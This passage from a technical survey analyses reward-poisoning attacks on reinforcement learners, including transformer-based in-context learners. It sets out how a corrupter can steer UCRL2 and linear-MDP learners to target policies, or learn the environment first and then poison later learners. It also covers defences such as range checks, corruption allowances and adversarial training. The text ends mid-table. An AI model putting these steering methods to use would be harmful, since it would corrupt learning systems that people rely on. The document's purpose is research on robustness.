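These figures assume that the false reward for each state-action pair stays the same throughout the run. A corrupter that adapts to the learner might do better, but against UCRL2 it can't get the cost below 0.1 per step in the long run. If UCRL2 almost always plays "toward y", its confidence intervals for the two "toward y" rewards narrow around their reported averages, u and v. The reward for "toward x" in y can't be below 0, so UCRL2 assigns "switch" a gain of at least 0.5u. To keep UCRL2 on the target, the corrupter therefore needs 0.1u + 0.9v to be at least 0.5u, so 0.9v ≥ 0.4u. The cost 0.1(1 − u) + 0.9v is then at least 0.1 + 0.3u, and so at least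 0.1.

The protection depends on the target. The table gives the results for all three suboptimal policies in the example, with a margin of 0.1.

| Target policy | χ in x | χ in y | Lowest false reward needed | Cost per step with rewards in [0,1] | True loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always toward y | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| Stay put | 0 | 5.0 | −5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Switch | 0.56 | 0 | 0.44 | falls to zero | 0.4 |

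The fifth column assumes that the corrupter leaves the target's rewards unchanged where the range permits it. Steering the learner to "stay put" would require a very large reward reduction, because its neighbour in y, "always toward x", spends only a tenth of its time in y. Lowering the neighbour's reward there hardly affects its gain.

"Switch" still requires little corruption. The corrupter only has to report a reward of 0.44 instead of 1 when the learner plays "toward x" in x. With an observed regret of 2,000 in a million steps, the learner deviates at most about 18,000 times, so the total corruption is at most about 10,000.

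A range check is therefore worth having, but the owner still has to test every policy that would do serious harm. The range should also be as narrow as the genuine rewards allow. If this learner accepted rewards down to −1, it would have no protection against the version of "always toward y" that takes little corruption.

### When the corrupter knows neither the environment nor the learner

The construction so far requires the corrupter to know the environment, because χ depends on gains and on the time spent in each state. A malicious seller who posts fake reviews to influence a shop's ranking system usually lacks this knowledge. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that a corrupter can gain this knowledge by making learners explore the environment for it.

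In this setting, a sequence of learners take turns in the same environment, which consists of episodes with discounted rewards. The corrupter sees only the states, actions and genuine rewards. For the first few learners, it replaces every reward with the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. All policies are then equally good, but a learner that neglected some action couldn't rule out that this action gives a slightly higher reward than the others. A learner that reliably finds near-optimal policies must therefore try every action in every state a certain number of times.

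The corrupter uses the resulting data to build a confidence set of possible environments, much as UCRL2 does. It then calculates a reduction in each reward that is large enough for every environment in the set. Once the reductions are guaranteed to be within a chosen tolerance of the best possible ones, the corrupter applies them to all remaining learners.

The average cost has two parts. One comes from the learners used for exploration. Their number grows only logarithmically with the total, so their share of the cost shrinks as more learners arrive. The other comes from the remaining learners and shrinks as each runs longer. This second part exceeds the bound for a fully informed corrupter only by the chosen tolerance times the share of steps on which these learners deviate.

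But the exploration can take many learners. Suppose each learner finds a policy within 0.01 of the optimum, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. If every policy that plays a given action spends at least a tenth of its discounted time in a particular state, the proof guarantees only about five tries of that action there per learner, with 90% probability. The theorem also requires every policy to visit every state, and the paper's main text contains no experiments.

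Another reason this theorem does not cover an agent that never restarts is that the corrupter feeds the coin tosses to early learners and then moves on to others that have never seen them. A single continuing agent would keep the coin tosses in its data, and they could affect its later choices. The result is more relevant to systems that deploy many separate learners on similar tasks, such as personal assistants that each adapt to one user. For those systems, keeping the environment and the algorithm secret is a weak defence.

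### Which larger problems resist cheap steering

When a problem has too many states to fit in a table, learners describe each state-action pair by a list of d numbers, called features, and apply what they learn about one pair to others with similar features. This also restricts the corrupter, because a false reward for one action affects the learner's estimate for any other action that shares its features.

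Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, work out when an attacker can still steer the learner with little corruption. They study linear MDPs with episodes of H steps, in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear functions of the features. The reward at step h is φ(s,a)·θ_h, where φ(s,a) is the feature vector and θ_h is a vector of weights. A tabular MDP is a special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature.

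They call an MDP attackable for a given target if a corrupter can steer any no-regret learner to it at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Their test looks for false weights θ̂_h that give the target's actions the largest possible advantage, or gap:

maximise the gap, subject to

1. Q̂_h(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q̂_h(s,a) + gap, for every other action a
2. φ(s,π†(s))·θ̂_h = φ(s,π†(s))·θ_h
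3. ‖θ̂_h‖₂ ≤ √d

Conditions 1 and 2 apply at every step h to every state the target policy can reach at that step. Q̂_h(s,a) is the total false reward for playing a in s and following the target policy afterwards. Condition 2 leaves the target policy's own rewards unchanged, as in the construction for tables, and condition 3 limits the size of the weights. The problem is convex, and by the theorem, the MDP is attackable exactly when the largest gap is positive.

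The third condition doesn't restrict the rewards to [0,1], and adding that restriction can reverse the test's result. Suppose the two-state example restarts every few steps and each state-action pair has its own feature, so that d = 4. For the target "always toward y", the largest gap is 0.82, so the test classifies the example as attackable. But the false rewards for "toward x" are then −0.62 in x and −1.62 in y. If all reported rewards must lie in [0,1], the largest gap is −0.8 and steering with little corruption is impossible, as in the version without restarts.

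Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues point out that their proof also works with a cap on each reward change instead of condition 3. In the example, the corrupter could succeed only if the cap exceeded 0.8. Their test reproduces earlier results of this kind, including a two-step problem by Rangi and colleagues (2022) in which the largest gap is −0.1 and a corrupter can't enforce the target.

One direction of the proof resembles the tabular argument. If the gap is positive, the corrupter reports false rewards only when the learner leaves the target policy, which a no-regret learner does in a vanishing share of episodes. The other direction uses LSVI-UCB, an optimistic learner for linear MDPs. If a small amount of corruption could steer this learner, its estimates would yield weights that satisfy all three conditions with a gap of at least zero, which is impossible when the largest gap is negative.

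A negative result therefore shows that at least one standard learner resists steering by small amounts of corruption, but other no-regret learners may not. The argument is even weaker when the largest gap is exactly zero, because it then covers only corruptions of the form that the test searches.

Sharing information between actions can also protect a learner with a table. In the two-state example, the genuine reward depends only on the state, so the learner could keep one average reward per state instead of one per state-action pair. Every policy visits each state on at least a tenth of its steps, so a total change that grows more slowly than T has a vanishing effect on both averages, and the learner still finds that x is the better state. Such a change therefore cannot enforce any wrong policy against this learner, not even "switch". However, if the genuine rewards did depend on the action,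 the learner would be averaging rewards that it should keep separate, and the protection would no longer be reliable.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also consider a corrupter who doesn't know the environment. It first steers the learner towards the target with provisional rewards, then uses the data from those episodes to design a lasting penalty for other actions. Against an optimistic, model-based learner, the cost grows as T^(3/4) in the number of episodes T, ignoring logarithms and factors for the problem's size. This result requires several conditions on how much data the corrupter can collect. If the procedure finds no suitable penalty, the problem may still be vulnerable to another method.

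Their experiments use three simulated control tasks. In Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot should run forwards. In MountainCar, a car has to climb a hill, and in Pendulum, a pendulum has to balance upright. The corrupter wanted the robot to run backwards, the car to climb the opposite hill and the pendulum to stay at 90 degrees. None of these tasks is a linear MDP, so the researchers trained a neural network to find features that make each task approximately linear. Because this training is random, different runs on the same task can produce both attackable and robust versions.

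They collected 100 versions of each kind and ran the corruption for up to 20,000 episodes on each. The table shows how often the outcome matched the test's prediction.

| Task | Attackable: cost levelled off | Attackable: learner adopted target | Robust: cost kept rising | Robust: learner didn't adopt target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
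| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test is more reliable when it predicts danger than when it predicts safety. In versions it classified as robust, the learner still adopted the target in 7% to 12% of cases. The cost figures are also somewhat uncertain, because a curve that levels off within 20,000 episodes may not stay level in a longer run.

The paper's conclusion describes the test as accurate for the original tasks, but its theoretical section cautions that the guarantee may not extend beyond the linear versions. The same task can also pass or fail depending on which features the network learns. An owner who uses this test should therefore run it on the features the deployed learner uses, and repeat it whenever those features change.

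## How much corruption a learner can withstand, and what it pays

As the last section showed, a corrupter can steer a no-regret learner with total corruption proportional to the learner's regret. Yet researchers have proved that several algorithms keep true regret of order √T + C, where C is the corruption budget. These two results seem to contradict each other. If a learner's regret is of order √T, a budget of order √T is enough to steer it to a policy that loses a fixed amount at every step. Its true regret then grows in proportion to T, although the guarantee limits it to a multiple of √T.

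The guarantees avoid this contradiction in two ways. Some are for learners that know C and explore more when it is large, which raises both their regret and the budget needed to steer them. Others don't require the learner to know C, but define C as the prepared count, which includes every change the corrupter was ready to make. Under that count, steering takes a budget of order T, so a bound of √T + C doesn't rule it out.

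### Why robustness costs reward on clean data

Suppose that in the two-state example a corrupter reports 0 instead of 1 the first C times the learner plays "toward x" in x. In a clean variant of the example, "toward x" in x really gives 0. The learner receives the same feedback in both cases until it has made that choice C times.

In the clean variant, the best policy is "switch", with a gain of 0.5. Each use of "toward x" in x forgoes a reward of 1 but raises the chance of being in x next from 0.1 to 0.9. The bias of x is 0.56 higher than that of y, so this higher chance is worth 0.44 and the net loss is 0.56. In the corrupted example, a learner that stops using the action can't get a gain above 0.5, so it loses at least 0.4 per step for the rest of the run. To avoid this, it has to use the action more than C times. It can't tell the two cases apart before then, so it does the same in the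 clean variant and loses more than 0.56C there.

The learner must try a suspect action more times if it looks only slightly worse than the best one. A corrupter needs a budget of gN to make an action's average reward look lower by g over N tries, so if its total budget is C, the learner needs about C/g tries to rule out this deception. Each try loses g if the action really is worse, so the total loss is about C per suspect action, whatever the gap.

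The loss caused by corruption grows with the number of actions. Suppose that one of K actions gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and the corrupter reports 0 the first C times the learner plays the good one. All actions look the same until the learner has played the good one more than C times. Averaged over which action is the good one, any learner wastes at least (K − 1)C/2 steps on the others before then, even if it knows C. With 10 actions and C = 1,000, that is 4,500 units of reward. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* cites a similar lower bound by Bogunovic and colleagues (2021), of order dC for linear bandits with d features. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower bound of order HdC for episodic linear MDPs, where H is the episode length.

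Regret also has to grow with C when the corrupter commits to its changes before the learner acts. In the two-state example, the corrupter can report a reward of 0.5 in both states. This uses 0.5 of its budget per step, so the budget lasts for 2C steps. During those steps the learner can't tell the example from its mirror image, in which y is the good state. In at least one of the two, the learner loses at least 0.4 per step on average, or at least 0.8C in total.

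### UCRL2 with an allowance for false rewards

A corrupter can easily fool the original UCRL2 in this way. Suppose it reports 0 for "toward x" in x. Over the first million steps with δ = 0.1, the confidence interval for that reward becomes too narrow to justify further tries after roughly 250 uses, though the doubling rule can extend this to about 500. After a hundred million steps, the maximum is still about 640 uses, because the width for an unused action grows slowly. A corrupter with a budget of 640 can therefore cause a true regret of about 40 million.

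A learner that knows C can widen its intervals by the most that the corruption could have shifted each average:

d_r(s,a) = original width + C / max{1, N(s,a)}.

Here C is the applied count for rewards. Suppose that C = 1,000 and the corrupter changes the first 1,000 rewards for "toward x" in x from 1 to 0. After N uses, where N is at least 1,000, the average reward is (N − 1,000)/N. Adding the allowance of 1,000/N brings it back to 1, the genuine reward, so the learner never underrates the action.

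The proof outlined earlier for UCRL2 shows what the allowance costs. The calculation below adapts that proof and is not a published theorem.

1. The genuine rewards still concentrate around their means, and the corruption shifts each average by at most C/N. The true MDP therefore lies in the widened confidence set with the same probability as before.
2. The optimistic gain is still at least ρ*, and the span of the optimistic bias is still at most D, because both facts depend only on the true MDP being in the set.
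3. The learner may now overestimate each reward by an additional 2C/N.
4. Within an episode, the doubling rule allows at most max{1, N} further visits to a pair. Summed over all episodes, the ratio of new visits to earlier ones is at most 1 + log₂ of the pair's final count.
5. Over all pairs, the extra regret is therefore at most 2C·SA·(1 + log₂(T/SA)), which is of order SAC·log T.

In the two-state example with C = 1,000 and a million steps, this adds about 151,000 to UCRL2's bound of 438,000. The actual increase in regret is much smaller. With the allowance, the learner in the clean variant gives up on "toward x" in x after roughly 2,800 to 5,600 uses and loses between 1,600 and 3,100 units of reward on them, compared with less than 300 without it. The guarantee covers only corruption budgets up to C, and a corrupter with a budget of 5,600 can make the learner abandon its best action.

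Corrupted transitions raise the regret bound more than corrupted rewards do. Suppose a corrupter can force the agent into a state of its choice up to C times. Each forced move shifts the estimated next-state distribution by up to 2/N in L1 distance, so the allowance added to the transition confidence intervals has to be 2C/N. The regret from an error in the transition estimate scales with the span of the optimistic bias, which can be as large as D. The wider intervals therefore add at most 2D·C·SA·(1 + log₂(T/SA)) regret, and each forced move can directly add up to D more. With a diameter of 100, the bound on the extra regret from 1,000 forced moves is about a hundred times the bound for 1,000 units of false reward.

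### Where wider intervals don't help

An allowance works for a table because every visit to a state-action pair counts equally. When learners use features, early observations can carry far more weight than later ones. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which each action is a number a with reward w·a, where w = 1. In the first C rounds, the learner can choose between −1 and 1, and the corrupter generates the rewards as if w were −1. In later rounds, the learner chooses between −ε and ε, and the rewards are genuine.

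A least-squares learner weights each observation by the square of its action. The C misleading rounds have a total weight of C, while each later round has a weight of only ε². It takes about C/ε² rounds to correct the sign of the estimate, and the learner loses 2ε in each. If ε = √(C/T), the error lasts for the whole run and the loss is about 2√(CT). With C = 1,000 and a million rounds, the loss is about 63,000. A wider interval doesn't help, because it extends equally far on both sides of the negative estimate, so its most favourable value still supports the wrong action.

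The remedy is to give less weight to observations that could change the estimate a lot. For this one-dimensional problem, the weight is

min{1, α·√Λ/|a|},

where Λ is 1 plus the weighted sum of squared actions so far and α is a small constant. With α = 1/C, the thousand misleading rounds have a combined weight of about 1.25 instead of 1,000. The learner then recovers after about 23,000 further rounds and loses about 1,500 units of reward in them. The loss is about 1.5C for any ε above about 0.002. Below that, the later rounds get full weight and the loss is at most about 2.2√T. The corruption therefore adds to the regret but no longer multiplies √T.

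He et al. (2022) introduced this weighting and obtained regret of order d√T + dC for linear bandits whose action sets change from round to round. Kim, Lee and Yun (2026), in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*, extend it to rewards that depend nonlinearly on the features, such as click probabilities. They also warn that more precise observations are no safer from corruption. A learner would normally trust an average over many clicks more because it has little random noise, but a corrupter can falsify it just as easily.

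Ye and colleagues apply similar weights to learning the transition probabilities in episodic tasks, with known rewards and a corrupter who acts after seeing the action. Their regret bound is again of order √T + C, but they assume the corrupter can't send the agent to a state it could never reach under the genuine probabilities. Their C also uses relative changes in probability, so raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a change of 1, as does raising one from 0.4 to 0.8.

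### When nobody knows C

Most of these results require the user to supply C. Without it, a learner can't determine how often to retry an action that looks bad. Let R be the learner's expected regret in the clean variant of the two-state example. Each use of "toward x" in x loses 0.56 there, so the expected number of uses is at most about 1.8R. With probability at least one half, the actual number is at most twice that, and a corrupter with a budget of 3.6R can then imitate the clean variant for the whole run. The learner's expected true regret in the original example is therefore at least about 0.2T.

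For example, if R is 2,000 after a million steps, a budget of 7,200 causes a true regret of at least 200,000. More generally, a learner with regret of order √T on clean data will fail at some applied budget of order √T. A bound of √T + C would be too low at that budget, so the corruption term must grow at least as fast as C², which reaches order T when C is of order √T. Wei and colleagues confirm that the C² term is unavoidable when the corrupter can observe the current action.

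A learner can easily match this lower bound by using a fixed allowance of about √T, whatever the true C is. If C is smaller than this, the regret is of order √T, and if C is larger, the regret can't exceed T, which is less than C². Lykouris and colleagues describe a version for episodic tasks with an allowance of √(T/SA), which adds SA·√(T/SA) = √(SAT) to the regret, the same order as the regret on clean data. In the two-state example with a million steps, the allowance would be 500. This is a reasonable default for an owner with no estimate of C.

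The prepared count allows stronger guarantees, but only for learners that make random choices. Against a deterministic learner such as UCRL2, the prepared and applied counts can be equal, and the argument above applies.

### Lykouris and colleagues: layers that check one another

Robust bandit algorithms often use action elimination. They try all the remaining actions equally often and remove an action once its highest plausible value falls below the lowest plausible value of another. Because they keep sampling actions that look slightly worse, early false rewards do less lasting damage to them than to an optimistic learner.

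In a task with many steps, equal sampling explores too slowly. If reaching a reward takes 20 correct choices in a row, with two actions at each step, random choices succeed about once in a million episodes. Lykouris and colleagues prove that naive elimination can have regret exponential in the episode length. Their algorithm therefore uses elimination to decide which actions are allowed and optimism to choose among them.

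The algorithm runs about log₂ T learners, called layers. Each episode is added to layer ℓ's separate data set with probability at most about 2^(−ℓ). If 1,000 episodes are corrupted, layer 10 receives at most about one of them on average, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Layer 10 can therefore protect its estimates with a small allowance for corruption, without knowing C. Lower layers receive more data and learn faster, but corruption may distort their estimates.

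Each episode proceeds as follows:

1. Starting from the top, each layer calculates upper and lower limits for the value of every action. It does this once with its own data and once with all the data, adding an allowance of 2^ℓ·H²/N in the second case, and keeps the tighter limits.
2. It passes down a list of the actions that could still be optimal. The layer below chooses the most optimistic policy using only those actions.
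3. The agent begins the episode with the policy of layer 1. At each step, it may switch from its current layer ℓ to a more robust layer n, with a probability of 2^(−(n−ℓ))/(2nH).
4. The episode's data go to the layer that was in control at the end.

Layers with different policies visit different states, so a robust layer may have no data on the states that a misled layer visits. This problem doesn't arise in bandits. The random switches solve it by occasionally letting the robust layer take over in the middle of an episode, so that it learns the values of those states and can correct the list of actions.

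The resulting regret bound is of order C·√T + C², ignoring factors for the size of the problem. It was the first sublinear guarantee for episodic tasks in which a corrupter can alter transitions and the learner observes only the outcomes of its own actions. But C multiplies √T, so the bound becomes useless once C reaches about √T.

### Wei and colleagues: guessing C and checking the guess

Wei and colleagues remove this multiplication. They start from a learner that must be given C, such as an episodic optimistic learner with an allowance, whose regret is of order √(SAT) + SA·C. They run several copies of it, each set to a different assumed budget. Before every episode, the algorithm picks one copy at random to act. The copy with the smallest budget acts in about half of the episodes, and the probability of picking a copy halves each time the assumed budget doubles.

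A million episodes show how this works, if we ignore constants and logarithms. The smallest assumed budget is about √T, here 1,024.

| Assumed budget | Chance of acting | Corruption the copy allows for | Corruption it receives if C = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1/2 | 512 | 2,500 |
| 2,048 | 1/4 | 512 | 1,250 |
| 4,096 | 1/8 | 512 | 625 |
| 8,192 | 1/16 | 512 | 313 |

Every copy needs the same allowance for corruption, because a copy designed for twice the budget acts half as often. The corrupter must fix its changes before the random draw that selects which copy acts, so it can't concentrate them on one copy. In this case, only the copy designed for a budget of 8,192 is reliably protected.

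To test the smallest guess, the algorithm divides each copy's total reward by its chance of acting, which estimates what the copy would have earned if it had acted in every episode. If a copy trails one with a larger assumed budget by more than its regret bound allows, the smallest guess must be too low. The algorithm then discards that guess and restarts all the copies with the remaining guesses. Until this happens, no copy can have performed much worse than the best-protected one, so undetected errors add only limited regret.

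The total regret is of order √(SAT) + SA·C when the learner does not know C, ignoring logarithms and factors of the episode length. The table compares this rate with earlier ones for unknown C over a million rounds, keeping only the dependence on T and C. The method by Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021) is impractical because its computation grows with the number of policies.

| Algorithm | Rate | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
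|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | (1 + C)·√T + C² | 111,000 | over 1 million | over 1 million |
| Chen, Du and Jamieson | √T + C² | 11,000 | over 1 million | over 1 million |
| Cheung and colleagues | (1 + C)^(1/4)·T^(3/4) | 100,000 | 178,000 | 316,000 |
| Wei and colleagues | √T + C | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

### Jin and colleagues: arbitrary rewards, limited changes to transitions

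Some learners have low regret even if the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, provided that the transitions stay fixed. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, extend this to transitions that also change. Those changes must be limited, because with arbitrary transitions, regret over T episodes of L steps can be as large as the smaller of T and √(2^L·T), up to a constant (Tian and colleagues, 2021, cited in the same paper). With 20 steps per episode, regret can grow linearly for about a million episodes.

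Their learner uses the same doubling rule as UCRL2 and widens the interval for each transition probability by an amount proportional to C_P/N, where C_P is the prepared count for transitions and N is the number of visits to the state-action pair. The published constant is 64, so with C_P = 1,000 the interval rules out no value until the pair has had more than 64,000 visits.

Widening alone isn't enough here. The learner works with losses instead of rewards, and estimates the loss in a state by dividing the observed loss by an upper limit on its chance of visiting that state. If this limit is 0.01 but an altered transition always takes the learner there, the estimated loss is on average 100 times too large. The learner may then avoid a state that the best policy visits.

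Jin and colleagues compensate by subtracting a bonus from the estimated losses of such states. The learner can't detect which episodes had altered transitions, so it can't match the bonus to each one. Instead, it groups episodes by the size of the visit limit (1/2 to 1, 1/4 to 1/2, and so on) and subtracts the largest bonus that could be necessary, but only in the first C_P/(2L) episodes of each group. Together, these bonuses offset the distortion over the whole run and add only about C_P·log T per state to the regret.

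The regret is of order √T + C_P, however much the rewards change. Another procedure achieves the same rate without knowing C_P, also by running copies with different assumed budgets. But this regret is measured against the best fixed policy in the altered environments. For true regret, the bound increases by the total corruption of both rewards and transitions. The reversed reward signal from the first section corrupts the rewards by an amount of order T, so the bound on true regret is also of order T and gives no protection.

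The bound for known C_P also multiplies C_P by L·S⁴·A. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps per episode, this factor is 100,000. Over a million episodes, the total loss can't exceed 5 million, so the bound is useless once C_P reaches 50, even ignoring logarithmic factors. The result establishes how regret has to grow with corruption, but it is little help in choosing a learner for a real system.

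*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) obtains a smaller corruption term when the transitions are fixed and only the losses change. The regret is of order U + √(U·C), where U grows only with log² T but is large when the best action is hard to distinguish from the others. If U = 10,000 and C = 1 million, √(U·C) is 100,000, a tenth of C. But this regret is measured on the altered losses. If the true losses are unchanged and only the learner's records of them are false, the regret again includes a term of order C.

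### What is missing for agents that never restart

No one appears to have published a guarantee of order √T + C for average-reward MDPs. The corruption allowance for UCRL2 needs no restarts, but the user has to know C. The algorithms that work when C is unknown rely on restarts in several places.

Wei and colleagues can compare their copies because the starting state of an episode doesn't depend on which copy acted before. In a continuing task, each copy would start wherever the previous one had left the agent, and might need D steps to get back to a good state. Longer turns would reduce this loss. With a diameter D of 20 and a million steps, turns of 20,000 steps would limit the total loss from switching to about 1,000. But that allows only 50 turns, so a copy with a 1/16 chance of acting would get about three.

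Long turns would also weaken the protection that random choice gives. In the episodic model, the corrupter fixes its changes for an episode before the algorithm draws a copy. During a turn of 20,000 steps, the corrupter could work out from the first few actions which copy is in control and use its budget only on the copies it wants to mislead.

The layered algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues depends on restarts even more directly. Within an episode, the agent can switch only to more robust layers, and it returns to layer 1 when the next episode starts. Without restarts, it would end up following the most robust and slowest layer permanently. Their analysis also limits the loss from each corrupted episode to at most H units of reward, because the corruption stops affecting the agent's position when the episode ends. Jin and colleagues use the same fact to bound how much an altered transition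 can change the probability of visiting a state. In a continuing task, the analysis has to use the diameter to limit these effects, as the calculation for UCRL2 does.

The closest published alternative for unknown C is the learner that Cheung and colleagues designed for gradual change in average-reward MDPs. Its regret bound in the table holds without restarts, but at C = 1,000 that bound is about 90 times as large as √T + C.

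## Learners for steady contamination, drift and worst-case dynamics

A budget for total corruption suits an attack that ends. If a sensor misreports 1% of all rewards, the budget C must grow in proportion to T, so a regret bound of order √T + C allows a fixed loss per step however long the agent runs. A budget is also a poor fit when the environment keeps changing, or when the designer knows only that it is one of a set of possible environments. Learners exist for these cases, but several of their guarantees compare the learner with a benchmark that changes with the corruption.

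### A fixed share of false rewards

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves this estimate part of the way towards a new target:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a' of Q(s',a') ],

where α is the step size and s' is the next state.

*Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) shows that if a share λ of the rewards is false, ordinary Q-learning converges to the values of a different MDP, in which each reward is the average of the genuine and false rewards, weighted by how often each occurs. In a version of the paper's example, going left gives 1, going right gives −1, and the choice has no other effect. A corrupter who reports −100 for left and 100 for right on 1% of visits changes the averages to −0.01 and 0.01, so the learner prefers right.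 Larger false rewards can make the error in the values arbitrarily large.

Their remedy replaces r in the update with a robust estimate, calculated from all the rewards recorded so far for that state-action pair:

1. Split the record into two halves.
2. Use the first half to find a low and a high cut-off.
3. In the second half, replace any value beyond a cut-off with the cut-off itself, then take the average.
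4. If the result still lies outside a threshold that tightens over time, cut it back to the threshold.

The trimmed average in step 3 is accurate only with high probability, so the last step prevents a single wildly inaccurate estimate from spreading to the values of other states.

With rewards between −R and R and λ below 1/16, the largest error in any Q value after T rounds is of order

1/√T + R·√λ/(1 − γ),

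ignoring logarithms and other factors in the first term. The second term never vanishes, however much data the learner collects. In 2026, Maity and Mitra proved that some such term is unavoidable when the learner knows only a limit on the rewards' variance. Their proof uses two environments that produce identical feedback, and a simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose that in one environment an action always gives 0, and the corrupter reports 10 on 1% of visits. In the other, the action really gives 10 on 1% of visits, and nobody interferes. The variance is at most 1 in both, but the true averages are 0 and 0.1. In general the difference is σ√λ, where σ is the standard deviation, and no amount of data reveals which environment is the real one.

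When rewards have a known range, a simple range check improves on the √λ term, which a 2024 conjecture held to be unavoidable in this case too. If every recorded reward lies between 0 and 1, changing 1% of them shifts an average by at most 0.01. In the two-state example, even a learner that uses plain averages still picks the best policy unless false rewards within this range make up more than 4/9 of the total. The robust estimate is for rewards with no known limit, where a range check could discard genuine values.

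Trimming removes rare genuine rewards along with false ones, which is a problem in tasks where success is rare. With λ = 0.01, two states, two actions, a million rounds and a 10% error probability, the published settings put the cut-offs about 13% from each end of a record of 10,000 rewards. An action that gives 1 on 5% of visits and 0 otherwise would then get an estimated reward of 0.

The 2024 method also needs a simulator that supplies a sample for every state-action pair in each round. The 2026 version learns from a single stream of experience and tolerates any λ below 1/2, but the data must come from a fixed policy that tries every action in every state. If this policy plays "toward x" 90% of the time in the two-state example, it loses 0.08 per step forever, so the guarantee covers the accuracy of the learned values but not regret during learning. The corruption term is also inversely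 proportional to the share of steps spent on the least-visited pair. That share is 1.8% here, which multiplies the term by about 56. Choosing actions by coin toss would reduce this factor to 4 but increase the loss to 0.4 per step. The lower bound doesn't contain this factor, so the factor may not be necessary.

Noise-free rewards are much easier to protect. If a state-action pair always gives the same genuine reward, the median of its reported rewards equals that reward when more than half of the reports are true. With λ = 0.4, the chance that at least half of the reports from 1,000 visits are false is at most about 2 in a billion. The learner in the two-state example could therefore recover every reward exactly, even with 40% of the reports false. It would still fail against the reversed signal, where every report is false.

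### Learners that train against attackers

A learner can also become robust through training. In-context reinforcement learning trains a neural network on many tasks and then fixes its parameters. On a new task, the network chooses each action based on the record of its past actions and rewards. This record replaces the tables and averages of an ordinary learner, so false rewards can mislead the network in the same way.

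*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) introduces AT-DPT, which adds a second phase of training to an existing network of this kind, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). DPT learns to predict the best action from a record. The second phase uses 200 tasks, each with its own attacker. In each round, the attackers adjust their false rewards to reduce the network's true reward, and the network is trained to predict the best action from the poisoned records.

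Their main test used bandits with five actions, whose average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. Each run lasted 500 steps, and the attacker altered the reward on a random 40% of them. Its budget let it shift one action's average observed reward by up to 1.2, enough to make the best action look like the worst. The table gives the true regret. An agent choosing at random would have a regret of about 167.

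| Learner | No attack | Random attack | Attack designed for this learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 33.9 | 92.5 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| Robust UCB (trimmed mean) | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

UCB is the standard optimistic bandit algorithm. The two robust baselines have built-in defences against corruption, but these helped little at this level of attack. AT-DPT did far better against attackers trained to mislead it, even though the test attackers came from separate training runs. But it had the highest regret of all six methods against crude random shifts, which suggests that its training had fitted it to a particular kind of attack.

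A harder test, in which the attacker could adapt to the record within a run, supports this reading. The regret of an AT-DPT trained on non-adaptive attackers rose from 22.8 to 88.1, about the same as for the ordinary algorithms. Training against adaptive attackers reduced it to 37.1 but raised the regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3.

In a small grid world with one goal worth 1 and another worth 2, AT-DPT collected 242 units of reward per episode and plain DPT collected 144, each under an attack designed for it. Without an attack, DPT collected 307 and AT-DPT only 267. Two conventional learners, natural policy gradient and Q-learning, collected 229 and 225 under attack, but they had first trained for 100 episodes on each task.

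Sasnauskas and colleagues sketch why the method might generalise but prove no regret bound. Training requires clean environments and a source of correct actions. When they replaced 30% of the correct actions with the second-best one, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2. The network's memory covered only one run of 500 steps, so these results don't show how the network would behave in an agent that never restarts.

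### Drift, and the danger of pooling old data

If the environment really changes, data that were once correct become misleading. Suppose the reward moves from x to y after 500,000 steps for the two-state learner that keeps one average reward per state. If the learner averages over its whole history, it rates x above y for another 500,000 steps and loses 0.8 on each, or 400,000 in total. If it uses only the latest 10,000 steps, it recovers after 5,000 and loses about 4,000.

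This method is called a sliding window. Cheung and colleagues apply it to UCRL2 and bound the dynamic regret, whose benchmark is the optimal gain at each step. A long window contains outdated data and a short one contains too little, so the best length depends on how much the environment changes:

W = 3 · S^(2/3) · √(A·T) / √(B_r + B_p + 1),

where B_r and B_p are the variation budgets for rewards and transitions. With one full reversal of the rewards in a million steps, W is about 4,800 in the two-state example.

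The learner also discards its evidence about which actions are bad, so it has to test them again. With the published confidence widths, it needs roughly 100 tries of "toward y" in each state per window, which adds more than 30,000 to the regret over the run. That is far more than UCRL2's regret would be in an unchanging environment, but much less than the 400,000 that the outdated averages would add.

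Standard bandit methods need only a sliding window to handle drift. In an MDP, a sliding window can fail because data from different periods may combine into a model of an environment that never existed. Cheung and colleagues show this with two states and two actions. During some periods, action 1 keeps the agent in its current state and action 2 moves it to the other state. During other periods, the actions do the opposite. The agent can always reach the other state in one step, so the diameter is 1 throughout.

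Suppose that the buttons swap functions every 1,000 steps and the window covers 4,000. The agent starts in state 1 and happens to press the following buttons:

| Steps | Button that moves the agent | State | Button pressed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
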